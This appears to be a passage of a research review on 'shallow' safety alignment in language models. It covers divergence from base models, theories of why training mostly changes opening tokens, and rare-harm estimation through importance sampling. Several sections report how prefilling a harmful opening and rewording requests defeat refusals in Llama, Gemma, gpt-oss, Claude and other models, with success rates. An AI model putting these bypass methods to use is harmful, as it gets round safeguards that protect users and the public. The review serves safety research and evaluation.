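The curve might also fall even if the training had nothing to do with harm. Once an answer is under way, its grammar and topic narrow down the next token, so any two competent models will tend to agree on it. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability of the actual next token in the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests that each had a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, in both the refusals and the harmful answers. Qi and colleagues also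 cite an earlier finding by Lin and colleagues that the gap between aligned and base models fades along ordinary text too.

Predictability probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Lyu and colleagues describe next-token probabilities of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. That leaves about half the probability for other tokens, so an aligned model could still differ substantially from its base.

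Low divergence can also hide a large safety effect. Suppose a base model has a refusal mass of 0.1 at the first token and its aligned version has 0.99. If the two models otherwise agree, the divergence is about 2.2. Suppose that later in a harmful answer, the probability of switching to a refusal at each token is 0.0001 for the base model and 0.02 for the aligned model. The divergence falls to about 0.09, and on a plot the training would seem to have worn off. But over 50 tokens, the aligned model would switch to a refusal 64% of the time and the base model about 0.5% of the time.

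*SafeCOMM* (2025), a later study of models fine-tuned on telecommunications text, reports that the divergence between three such models and their unaligned base models was high for the first few tokens and then fell quickly. It treats this as token-level proof that the fine-tuning degrades safety. But Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Gemma models that refused almost every plain request, so the pattern can't show that safety has degraded. *SafeCOMM*'s point that a model may open with a refusal and then comply is more relevant, because a first-token measurement would count such an answer as safe.

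Comparing harmful text with harmless text should help to separate safety effects from predictability. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) did this by counting "base-favored" tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. The count fell over the course of the answer and was higher in harmful contexts than in harmless ones at every position. The paper interprets the higher count as a sign that alignment is less complete in harmful contexts. However, these tokens are less probable in the aligned model, so a higher count could equally mean that training suppressed more tokens where the content was harmful. The base model was also Llama-3.1-8B while the aligned model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so part of the difference may come from the change of version.

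Averaging divergence over whole answers can also make the result depend on their length. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one. The models' unsafe answers had a lower average divergence from the base model than their safe answers, which the paper takes as evidence that the unsafe answers come from what the base model had already learned. This fits the shallow-alignment reading, but length could account for part of the difference. If divergence is highest at the start, a short refusal will have a higher average than a long harmful answer, even if both diverge equally at each position they share.

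Two other training methods produced curves with different shapes. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. The divergence between the models before and after this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The training still made replies much safer. In one version based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average share of safe replies on five multi-turn tests rose from 66.3% to 90.4%. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. The curve therefore seems to peak at the tokens that determine what kind of answer follows, which in an ordinary chat model are the opening words.

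The other method, reported in *SAVeR²* (2026), trains reasoning models for safety. On safety data, the divergence from the base model stayed high through both the reasoning and the final answer, while on general data it stayed very low. Later divergence therefore doesn't have to fall to zero when the context is predictable. But a new style of reasoning about harmful requests would also raise the divergence, even if the answers were no safer.

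### Fixing the start of the answer

The stronger evidence for shallow alignment comes from a behavioural test. Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with opening tokens from the same 330 harmful answers and let the model continue. GPT-4 scored each result for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a score of 5 counted as harmful.

| Tokens fixed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | near 0% |
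| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Most of the rise came from the first five tokens. Going from 20 to 40 tokens added less than one percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. The test counts harmful answers, so predictable text can't explain this result as it might explain a low divergence. If Llama 2 had been likely to return to a refusal after a harmful start, as the invented aligned model was, the rates would have been much lower.

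The training still had some effect after the opening. With 40 tokens fixed, 43% of the answers did not get the top score for harm. Some of these were probably refusals, and others may have been vague or incomplete answers, but the two can't be told apart by score. For comparison, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the plain requests with no tokens fixed.

The decoding rule may have raised the harmful rates somewhat. Qi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6. With a top-p that low, refusal tokens might never be sampled in the middle of an answer, even with a refusal mass of 0.3 there. Sampling from the full distribution could have produced more late refusals, but the decoding rule seems unlikely to account for a rise from near zero to 42%.

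A larger limitation is that another model wrote the fixed text. Llama-2-7B-Chat would hardly ever produce these openings itself, so 42% is not the probability of harm when it doesn't begin with a refusal in ordinary sampling. It might instead begin with a warning or a general remark, which might lead to harm less often. The test is therefore only indirect evidence about jailbreaks other than prefilling.

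The test also changes two things at once, because an answer with 40 fixed tokens is further along than one with five and contains more harmful text for the model to continue. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful continuation can resume even after a long refusal, so position is not the whole explanation.

More standard refusal training does not seem to solve the problem. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests paired with plain refusals, along with harmless instructions to keep it useful. With 25 tokens of a harmful answer fixed, the model still gave harmful answers 75.3% of the time, and with 100 tokens, 84.3%. These rates are higher than those Qi and colleagues reported, but the training and test conditions differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra refusals made the model worse. Training on examples that switch from harmful text to a refusal lowered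 the rates much more.

### Newer models

Llama 2 is only one model, from 2023, and it could be unusually weak after the opening of an answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on newer models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Well-trained models rarely write long harmful answers, so they generated them with a GPT model they had deliberately misaligned. These answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They gave each tested model the opening of a harmful answer, cut at various lengths, and searched the next 50 tokens it generated for refusal phrases.

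For some models, including gpt-oss, refusal rates on the AdvBench requests fell from about 100% with no tokens fixed to below 10% with 25 fixed. With 500 tokens fixed, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 refused between 0% and 1.3% of the requests in each of four harmful sets. Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues describe as deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of requests with 100 tokens fixed. Refusal thus seems to weaken at different depths in different models, and "a few tokens" may be a better description of how developers trained some models than of aligned models in general.

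These figures are not directly comparable with the ones for Llama 2, because Zhang and colleagues counted refusals within 50 tokens, while Qi and colleagues counted harmful answers. Refusals can fall without harmful answers rising by the same amount. As before, the texts also came from another model. Still, a fall in refusals from about 100% to below 10% is too large for these problems to explain easily, and it appeared in models from several developers.

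A larger study, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), scored harm directly. It tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, using 23 types of fixed opening. An answer counted as harmful only if two separate judge models both rated it as strong help with the request. Every model was vulnerable. Among six large recent models, the most effective single type of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for several others, including Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. The thinking version of Qwen3-Next resisted better, but for 75% of requests at least one of the openings worked.

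Each type of opening in this study had five variants, and an attack counted as a success if any of the five worked on a request. Struppek and colleagues then reported the most successful type for each model. To check how much the repeated attempts contributed, they also asked each question the same number of times without a fixed opening. That comparison matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Its attack result is therefore weak evidence of shallow alignment. Kimi-K2-Thinking is a better example because it was among the models that refused most consistently without a fixed opening.

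Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family, and they were more vulnerable only in a group of Qwen3 reasoning models. This weakens the objection that shallow alignment is peculiar to the small models in which researchers usually measure it. But Struppek and colleagues compared types of opening and did not systematically vary their length. Their results therefore show that imposed openings defeat refusal in large open models, but not how quickly refusal weakens from one token to the next.

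### Who can still fix the opening

Some providers used to offer prefilling as an ordinary feature. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Claude had an interface for it, and Anthropic recommended it in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* for skipping preambles, keeping to a required format and staying in character during role-play. Anthropic has since removed it from its newer models. A release note for the developer toolkit Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), describes it as unsupported in Claude 4.6 and later models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, prefilling returns an error on both models, as it did on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic still documents the feature for models that support it.

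Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the Claude Sonnet 4 test on Claude Fable 5.2 through the public interface. The restriction blocks one way of getting past the opening, but it does not change the model's probabilities at later positions. If the model samples a compliant opening by itself, or a jailbreak leads it to one, the rest of the answer still depends on those probabilities. Open-weight models have no equivalent restriction, because anyone who runs one can supply the start of its answer.

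## Why safety training changes mainly the opening words

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why aligned models diverge from base models mainly in the first few tokens. Some concern the text and rewards a model learns from, and others concern how strongly each token can change the model during training. Most of these explanations could be true together, but they imply different ways to make refusal last further into an answer.

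### What the examples leave out

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate refusals that people wrote. Qi and colleagues point out that it would be unnatural for a person to write part of a harmful answer and then refuse. For a refusal made of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the training minimises

−Σₜ ln p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

Every context in this sum is a harmful request followed by the start of a refusal. None is a harmful request followed by twenty tokens of instructions, so training affects the model's predictions there only indirectly, through the weights that all its predictions share.

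People also tend to put a refusal at the start of a reply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* lists this habit as one of three causes of shallow alignment, along with the penalty for drifting from the base model and the influence of early tokens on the rest of the answer. Trained models seem to pick up the habit, since their refusals open with stock phrases.

The same pattern may extend beyond refusals. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that the features separating preferred from rejected responses are concentrated early in the text, even when people wrote the responses. Models trained to predict preferences and models trained with DPO both did about as well or better with only the first 40 to 50% of the tokens as with full responses. However, half a response is much more than a few tokens, so this result shows only that the later text adds little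 to the comparison.

Missing training examples probably don't fully explain why refusal doesn't carry over from the start of an answer to the middle. Models often apply what they learned to contexts absent from training, and an aligned model refuses many requests unlike any in its training data.

### Rewards and the drift penalty

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training rewards or penalises them. Qi and colleagues argue that a model that already opens with a refusal will almost never produce the harmful text that would draw a penalty. Suppose a model opens compliantly with probability a, and then gives a harmful answer with probability b. The expected harm is a × b. Its gradient is b × a(1 − a) with respect to the log-odds of a compliant opening, and a × b(1 − b) with respect to the log-odds of harm after that opening. Some invented values show what happens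 as a falls:

| Compliant opening (a) | Harm after it (b) | Gradient at the opening | Gradient after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |

In the first row the two gradients are equal, so reinforcement learning does not inherently change the opening more than the rest of the answer. The imbalance appears once refusals are common, and developers usually make them common before reinforcement learning by running supervised fine-tuning on refusals. In the third row both gradients are almost zero, although the model would still give a harmful answer nine times in ten after a compliant opening. A training run with 10,000 answers would contain only about ten such openings.

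An experiment on the reverse problem, in which models could learn harmful behaviour through reinforcement learning, supports this reasoning. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) put base and chat models through the same training. Two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned a lot of harmful behaviour, while chat models of the same size learned little or none. According to the paper, training can reinforce only what a model already generates, and safety training keeps harmful behaviour out of the samples. Penalties should have the same limit, though the experiment did not test them.

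Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the argument into a theorem. Let hₜ be the expected harm of an answer given its first t tokens. Position t then contributes to the gradient of expected harm the average of

Cov( hₜ , ∇ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where Cov is the covariance over possible next tokens and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing. Young calls the point after which the harm is settled the "harm horizon". If the opening settles it, shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, and more data or better optimisation would not deepen it.

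But the opening words don't fully determine how harmful an answer is. In the prefilling test on Llama 2, 43% of answers did not receive the top harm score even after 40 harmful tokens. The gradient at positions after a harmful opening is small mainly because an aligned model seldom reaches them. This is a weaker claim than Young's, and it leaves open whether training would work if it took the model to those positions more often.

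The drift penalty is the third part of the argument. Reinforcement learning usually minimises something like

λ × (expected harm) + KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base model or another frozen starting point, and λ sets the weight given to harm. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token* argues that the KL term encourages training to adapt only the first few tokens, because this preserves the model's usefulness. Changing the opening is certainly cheap, since base models that start with a refusal usually continue it.

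However, the penalty does not by itself favour a shallow solution. With enough freedom, the best model under this objective multiplies the probability of every harmful answer by e^(−λ) relative to the harmless ones, wherever in the answer the harm begins. If the base model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time after "Sure" and λ is 5, the best model does so about 6% of the time. The KL penalty for a change after "Sure" is weighted by how often the model says "Sure", so it becomes very small once refusals are common, but the benefit of the change shrinks at the same rate. The penalty therefore makes shallow alignment more likely only when training stops before reaching the best solution.

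DPO needs a separate explanation because it trains on fixed pairs of responses. The loss lowers the probability of harmful text at every position in the unsafe response, whether or not the model would have written it. The opening can still dominate, because the loss multiplies all the gradients in a pair by a weight that falls as the model learns to prefer the safe response, and the opening can supply much of that preference. For example, if training raises the probability of "I" as the first word of the safe response from 0.1 to 0.99, and lowers the probability of "Sure" as the first word of the unsafe response from 0.8 to 0.001, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.29 with a typical β of 0.1. The later tokens then keep more than half of their training signal.

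### Tokens the model already predicts

Lyu and colleagues look for the cause in the base model's own predictions. Once a refusal or a harmful answer is under way, a base model tends to continue it, and they call this tendency autoregressive consistency. Formally, for any small number ε there is a position t_c such that, at every later position,

p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₜ) > 1 − ε

The base model assigns each remaining token a probability close to 1. Lyu and colleagues assume this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data.

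If the correct token has probability p, its log-loss is −ln p, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the token's own logit is p − 1. The gradient has size 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.9 when p is 0.1, which is 90 times as large. If a base model rarely opens with "I" but confidently completes a refusal that has started, most of the gradient will come from the opening.

The proof extends this to the whole vocabulary. The softmax Jacobian A is a table of how much each token's probability changes when each logit changes. Its entries are products of probabilities, and they all become small when one token has nearly all the probability. Lyu and colleagues show that the sum of the squared entries obeys

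‖A‖² ≤ 1 − p² < 2ε

The first step holds because the eigenvalues of A lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of squared entries cannot exceed the sum of the diagonal. The second step uses the assumption that p is above 1 − ε.

Next they assume a limit C on how strongly the logits respond to the model's weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probabilities at a late position is then smaller than C√(2ε). The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by p, so each late token in supervised fine-tuning contributes less than

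C√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

In DPO, the same limit applies to the late tokens of both the safe and the unsafe response, apart from the factor that weights each pair of responses.

These limits describe the first training step, and Lyu and colleagues extend them to a whole run by induction. Small gradients leave the probabilities of late tokens almost unchanged, so the model is still nearly certain of those tokens at the next step, with a slightly larger ε. By their theorem, if the learning rate is low enough for the number of steps, supervised fine-tuning or DPO keeps the distributions at late positions within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

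The result also applies to harmful text that never appears in supervised training. When a base model is almost certain of the next harmful token, small changes to the logits from any cause barely affect its probabilities. This could explain why refusal carries over so poorly to the middle of a harmful answer.

### How much of the theorem survives

The assumption holds only loosely in the two base models that Lyu and colleagues measured. For both refusals and harmful answers, the average probability of the actual next token settled near 0.5 instead of near 1. The researchers say this supports a "soft" version of the assumption.

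At a probability of 0.5, the bound on the norm of the Jacobian is √0.75, or about 0.87. No softmax Jacobian can have a norm above 0.5, so the bound rules nothing out. The argument still works well for late tokens that are nearly certain, such as the end of a stock phrase, but an average probability of 0.5 means that many late tokens are less certain than that.

The one-token calculation still applies, but in a weaker form. The size of the gradient for a token with probability p is 1 − p, so later tokens with an average probability of 0.5 have an average gradient of 0.5, however the probabilities are spread. An opening token with a probability of 0.1 has a gradient of 0.9, which is less than twice as large. There are also far more later tokens. Qi and colleagues quote the start of a 325-token Llama 2 refusal. In a refusal of that length, five opening tokens at 0.9 add up to 4.5, while the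 other 320 at 0.5 add up to 160. Based on gradient size alone, most of the training signal would come from the later text.

Gradients also have directions, though, and this may rescue part of the explanation. If every refusal begins with "I", the first-token gradients all push the same logit upwards. Later tokens differ from one refusal to the next, so their gradients may partly cancel. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, analyses the first token in this way. The gradient of its loss with respect to the model's last-layer activations is

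g = W(p − e)

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, e is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and W contains one direction for each token in the vocabulary. When all the refusals start with the same token, every gradient contains the same direction from W.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, roughly the number of directions that carry substantial weight. For the table of correct first tokens, it equals one divided by the share of the most common token. If all refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1, and if four openings are equally common, it is 4. In experiments on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the gradients and activations had higher stable ranks when the openings were more varied. This supports the idea that repeated openings reinforce one another, but Labunets examined only the first position, so the idea that gradients at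 later positions cancel is still a guess.

The theorem's condition on the learning rate is another problem, because it limits how far the weights can move in total. Suppose the tolerance at late positions is 0.01. If C also limits how strongly the opening logits respond to the weights, the theorem's conditions imply that no opening token's probability can change by more than about 0.07, which is far too little to turn "Sure" into a refusal. The theorem therefore applies to successful safety training only if the opening logits respond much more strongly than C allows at late positions, and Lyu and colleagues do not show that they do.

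This mechanism is plausible but not guaranteed. Late tokens affect what the model learns less than their number suggests, especially in stock phrases, but they still have some effect. If the mechanism is right, the effects of safety training should fade gradually rather than stop abruptly after a few tokens.

### Incomplete learning

In late 2025, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that training starts to change the model at every position but doesn't complete the change at later ones. They give two reasons why gradients would weaken with position. One is that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the gradient as it passes through the attention layers. The other is that early tokens influence all later predictions, so they receive gradients from many terms of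 the loss, while a late token receives them mainly from its own.

Both reasons are open to doubt. During supervised training, a transformer predicts every position in parallel and each prediction passes through the same number of layers, so the direct path to the loss is no longer for a late token than for an early one. The model also uses the same weights at every position, so there are no separate early-position weights that could receive more of the gradient. Bach and colleagues define the relevant quantity, the size of the gradient of ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), but in their experiments they measure probabilities and behaviour instead.

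The main evidence is the number of tokens that are more probable in the base model than in the aligned one. In harmful contexts, this number fell from about 45 in the first three positions to 35 from position 15 onwards. In ordinary contexts, it fell from about 30 to 25. The most frequent of these tokens were an end-of-text marker, brackets, line breaks and quotation marks, which suggests that much of the difference between the models is in formatting.

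A later result contradicts their view that a high count of base-favoured tokens is a sign of incomplete learning. They trained four models to suppress these tokens, and prefilling became less successful against all four, with its success rate against Llama 3.1 falling from 90.1% to 14.8%. But base-favoured tokens became more frequent in all four models. Completing the learning should have lowered the count, so the count more likely reflects how much training has suppressed.

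Another of their experiments is more informative. At each step of an answer, they lowered the logit of every base-favoured token v by

α × ( z_base(v) − z_aligned(v) )

where α sets the strength. This exaggerates the difference between the aligned model and its base. With the first four tokens of a harmful answer fixed, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 47.5% of the time under normal decoding and 0.2% with the adjustment. Most scores on general tests changed by no more than about one percentage point, though one test of toxic language fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

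The aligned model must still differ from its base after four harmful tokens, in a direction that favours safe answers. If the two models were identical after the opening, the adjustment would have been zero and changed nothing. This fits the latent-safety reading better than the strict version of shallow alignment. But four tokens is a very short opening, and the models could have recovered at the fifth or sixth token. The same result after 50 tokens would be much stronger evidence.

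### Telling the explanations apart

The clearest disagreement is about what determines the size of a token's gradient. Lyu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the token's probability, while Bach and colleagues attribute it to the token's position as well. A direct test would compare the gradients of early and late tokens that have the same probability, in a base model at the start of safety training. None of these papers reports such a test. The nearest measurement comes from Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned an already aligned Llama 2 on harmful answers and found the largest gradients at the first few tokens. Those tokens also had the highest loss, meaning the lowest probability, so the result fits both explanations.

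Some indirect evidence counts against a strong effect of position. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that switch to a refusal after 50 harmful tokens. The attack success rate with 50 tokens fixed was then 9.0%, compared with 80.4% after training on plain refusals. If gradients were very weak that far into a response, the model should have had difficulty learning the switch. Both other explanations predict the improvement, because the examples supply the missing contexts and because a refusal token is improbable in the middle of a harmful answer, which makes its gradient large.

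Lyu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the start matters during generation. They inserted 25 tokens of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. After training on plain refusals, the model failed to return to a refusal 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% when the harmful tokens came at the start. The immediately preceding text therefore seems to matter more than the position in the answer. This is good evidence that models continue whatever they have begun, but it doesn't show that this tendency caused the shallow training. Ordinary training data contain no refusals interrupted by harmful text, so the missing-examples explanation predicts the same failure.

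Young predicts that, late in a harmful answer, an aligned model will differ from its base but will be no more likely to return to a refusal. Safety training could change the model's later predictions by accident because all positions share the same weights. Young proposes testing the prediction without further training, by giving both models the same harmful text and recording the KL divergence and the refusal mass at each position. Young, whose paper is purely theoretical, did not run the test. The adjusted-decoding result suggests that the prediction fails after four tokens, at least for Llama 3.1, since exaggerating the difference between the models restored safe answers.

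## Sampling, temperature and rare harmful answers

Safety training makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible, and a small probability matters more the more often people ask. If each sampled answer to a request is harmful with probability q, and the samples are independent, then n samples include at least one harmful answer with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At a query risk of 0.0001, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 1% in 100 samples and about 63% in 10,000. In 10,000 samples, the invented Model A, with a query risk of 0.0009, would almost certainly produce a harmful answer, while Model B, at 0.00001, would have a 9.5% chance of producing one. Those 10,000 samples could come from one persistent user or from thousands of users who each ask once.

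### Ten thousand answers to one request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested this on five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026). They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without jailbreaks. For each request they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at temperature 1. A judge model trained for this test set scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

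| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five models, the count rose from one request to 56. If every request carried the same risk, Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% would correspond to a query risk of about 0.00002, and Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% to about 0.00013.

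A few requests must have been much riskier than the rest, though. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of them within 100 samples, while a uniform risk of 0.00013 per sample would have produced about 1%. The spread of risk affects how many requests yield a harmful answer. If ten requests each have a risk of 0.0001, about six of them will yield a harmful answer within 10,000 samples. If one has a risk of 0.001 and the other nine have none, the average risk is the same, but only one request will ever yield a harmful answer.

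This unevenness can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on greedy answers. With 100 samples on the subset, Llama did better, at 11% against Qwen's 17%. On the full set, the order reversed after about 1,000 samples, and by 10,000 Llama was ten points worse. The reason seems to be that Qwen's risk is concentrated in fewer requests, while Llama's is spread over more of them. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many times people will ask.

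A query risk doesn't show where in an answer the risk arises. In an example from Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal began "I can't provide information" and its harmful answer began "I can provide you with general information". Both start with "I", so a refusal mass that included "I" would have counted both openings as refusals. Angell and colleagues don't report how often harmful answers diverged from refusals within the first few tokens and how often they diverged later, which a test of shallow alignment would need.

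### Estimating risks too small to count

Counting harmful answers is slow when they are rare. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They draw answers from a less safe variant of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. With p for the original model, u for the variant and k sampled answers y₁ to yₖ, the estimate is

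q̂(x) = (1/k) × Σᵢ ( p(yᵢ | x) / u(yᵢ | x) ) × h(yᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, as before. The estimate is right on average because the variant's probabilities cancel:

Σ u(y | x) × ( p(y | x) / u(y | x) ) × h(y) = Σ p(y | x) × h(y) = q(x)

Suppose the original model's risk is 0.0001 and the variant gives a harmful answer 10% of the time. Among 1,000 answers from the variant, about 100 will be harmful, and their weights will average 0.001. The estimated risk is then 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 0.0001. This estimate uses about 100 harmful answers, whereas 1,000 answers from the original model would most likely include none.

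The weights can make the estimate unreliable because each one is the product of a ratio for every token in the answer, so small differences compound. If the original model makes each of 200 tokens 2% less likely than the variant does, the weight is about 0.018. When the variant is too different from the original, a few answers with large weights dominate the estimate. The ideal variant would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal q, and a single sample would give the exact risk, but building such a variant would require knowing q.

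The method matched estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around 0.0001. The reduction in samples was larger for rarer behaviour. In a separate test on harmless questions, Angell and colleagues estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts. The method helped more with flattery, which was less common.

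The brute-force estimates are imprecise for small risks. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true risk from about 0.0005 to 0.0018, and the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. The agreement therefore supports the method only for risks down to roughly 0.0001. The paper also lists much smaller estimates, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, which are too small to confirm by counting. These estimates may well be too low, because the original model could produce a kind of harmful answer that the variant rarely writes.

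Earlier studies measured narrower quantities. According to Angell and colleagues, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often prompts from a given distribution lead to one specified output under deterministic decoding. Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk of a request from the probability of a fixed, handwritten harmful text, which leaves out harmful answers worded differently.

Importance sampling makes it practical to compare many wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around refusals. The rewrites often shifted the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the most harmful rewrite. The researchers then drew 100 fresh samples for each of 100 requests. Using the worst rewrite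 raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some rewrites may have softened a request slightly, but most kept its meaning, so a model's refusal of one wording is weak evidence that it will refuse another.

These estimates can also feed a forecast. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose risk is at or below some threshold τ, then the probability that at least one of m new requests exceeds the threshold is

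1 − F(τ)ᵐ

If 1% of requests are above the threshold, a set of 100 new requests has a 63% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewrites and predicted the worst risks among the other 70% fairly accurately. They seem to have split the individual rewrites at random, in which case most requests had versions in both parts. Forecasting the risk of new requests would be harder.

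The method needs the model's weights, both to make the variant and to compute the probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

### How many flagged answers are harmful

The judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated samples, as harmful answers do. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, then n harmless answers produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.0001, the judge would flag 63% of requests after 10,000 samples even if every answer were harmless, which is close to the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

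Importance sampling doesn't remove these errors. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out what any automated judge measures. In the notation used here, with s for the share of harmful answers that the judge catches,

probability that an answer is flagged = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Brute-force counting and importance sampling both estimate the probability that the judge flags an answer, so their agreement shows that the statistics work, but not that the flagged answers are harmful. False positives matter more as harmful answers get rarer. If the judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones, 99% of flagged answers are harmful when a query has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. That share falls to 50% when the chance is 0.01% and to 9% when it is 0.001%.

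Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors could distort their estimates, but they report no human check of the flagged answers and no correction for false alarms. However, only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B had a flagged answer, so the judge's false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers can't have been much above 0.00002. If the rate were the same for every model, false alarms would explain at most 17.9 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%, and about 68% of all requests to Llama would still have produced a truly harmful answer.

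That calculation assumes the judge errs equally often on all models, which is doubtful. A vague answer with a warning attached is easier to misjudge than a flat refusal, and Llama may write more of those vague answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy depends on the model, the attack and the kind of harm. The researchers ran several attacks on four open models, kept only the answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged, and had people label 6,642 of them. Many were harmless. Four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a balanced selection of these answers, and Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests were among the hardest to judge. Because one judge had already flagged every answer in the set, this low accuracy applies to difficult cases, not to all answers. But a count of requests with at least one flagged answer depends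 on those difficult cases.

Repeated sampling led to more false alarms, meaning answers wrongly counted as harmful. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Its random spelling changes may produce stranger answers than the unaltered requests that Angell and colleagues used, so the correction might be smaller for their results.

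Smaller runs suggest a more moderate effect. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), 59% of flagged greedy answers were truly harmful, compared with 54% of flagged samples from runs with only one flagged sample. False alarms often affected sampling less than greedy decoding, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers. If the 54% figure held for Llama-3.1-8B and every affected request had only one flagged answer, the 74.0% would fall to about 40%, still far above the 1.6% for greedy answers. The true precision could be lower, since those runs used fewer samples, and their attacks made harm more common. It could also be higher for requests with dozens of flagged answers.

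Nguyen and colleagues offer the closest thing to a direct check. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 plain harmful requests 100 times each at temperature 0.8, and then scored the answers in several ways. The figures are the share of requests with at least one success:

| How an answer counted as a success | One answer | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| It contained no phrase from a refusal list | 0% | 100% |
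| A trained classifier rated it risky | 0% | 80% |
| A larger model scored it by the StrongREJECT instructions | 0% | 50% |
| A person read it | not reported | about 42% |

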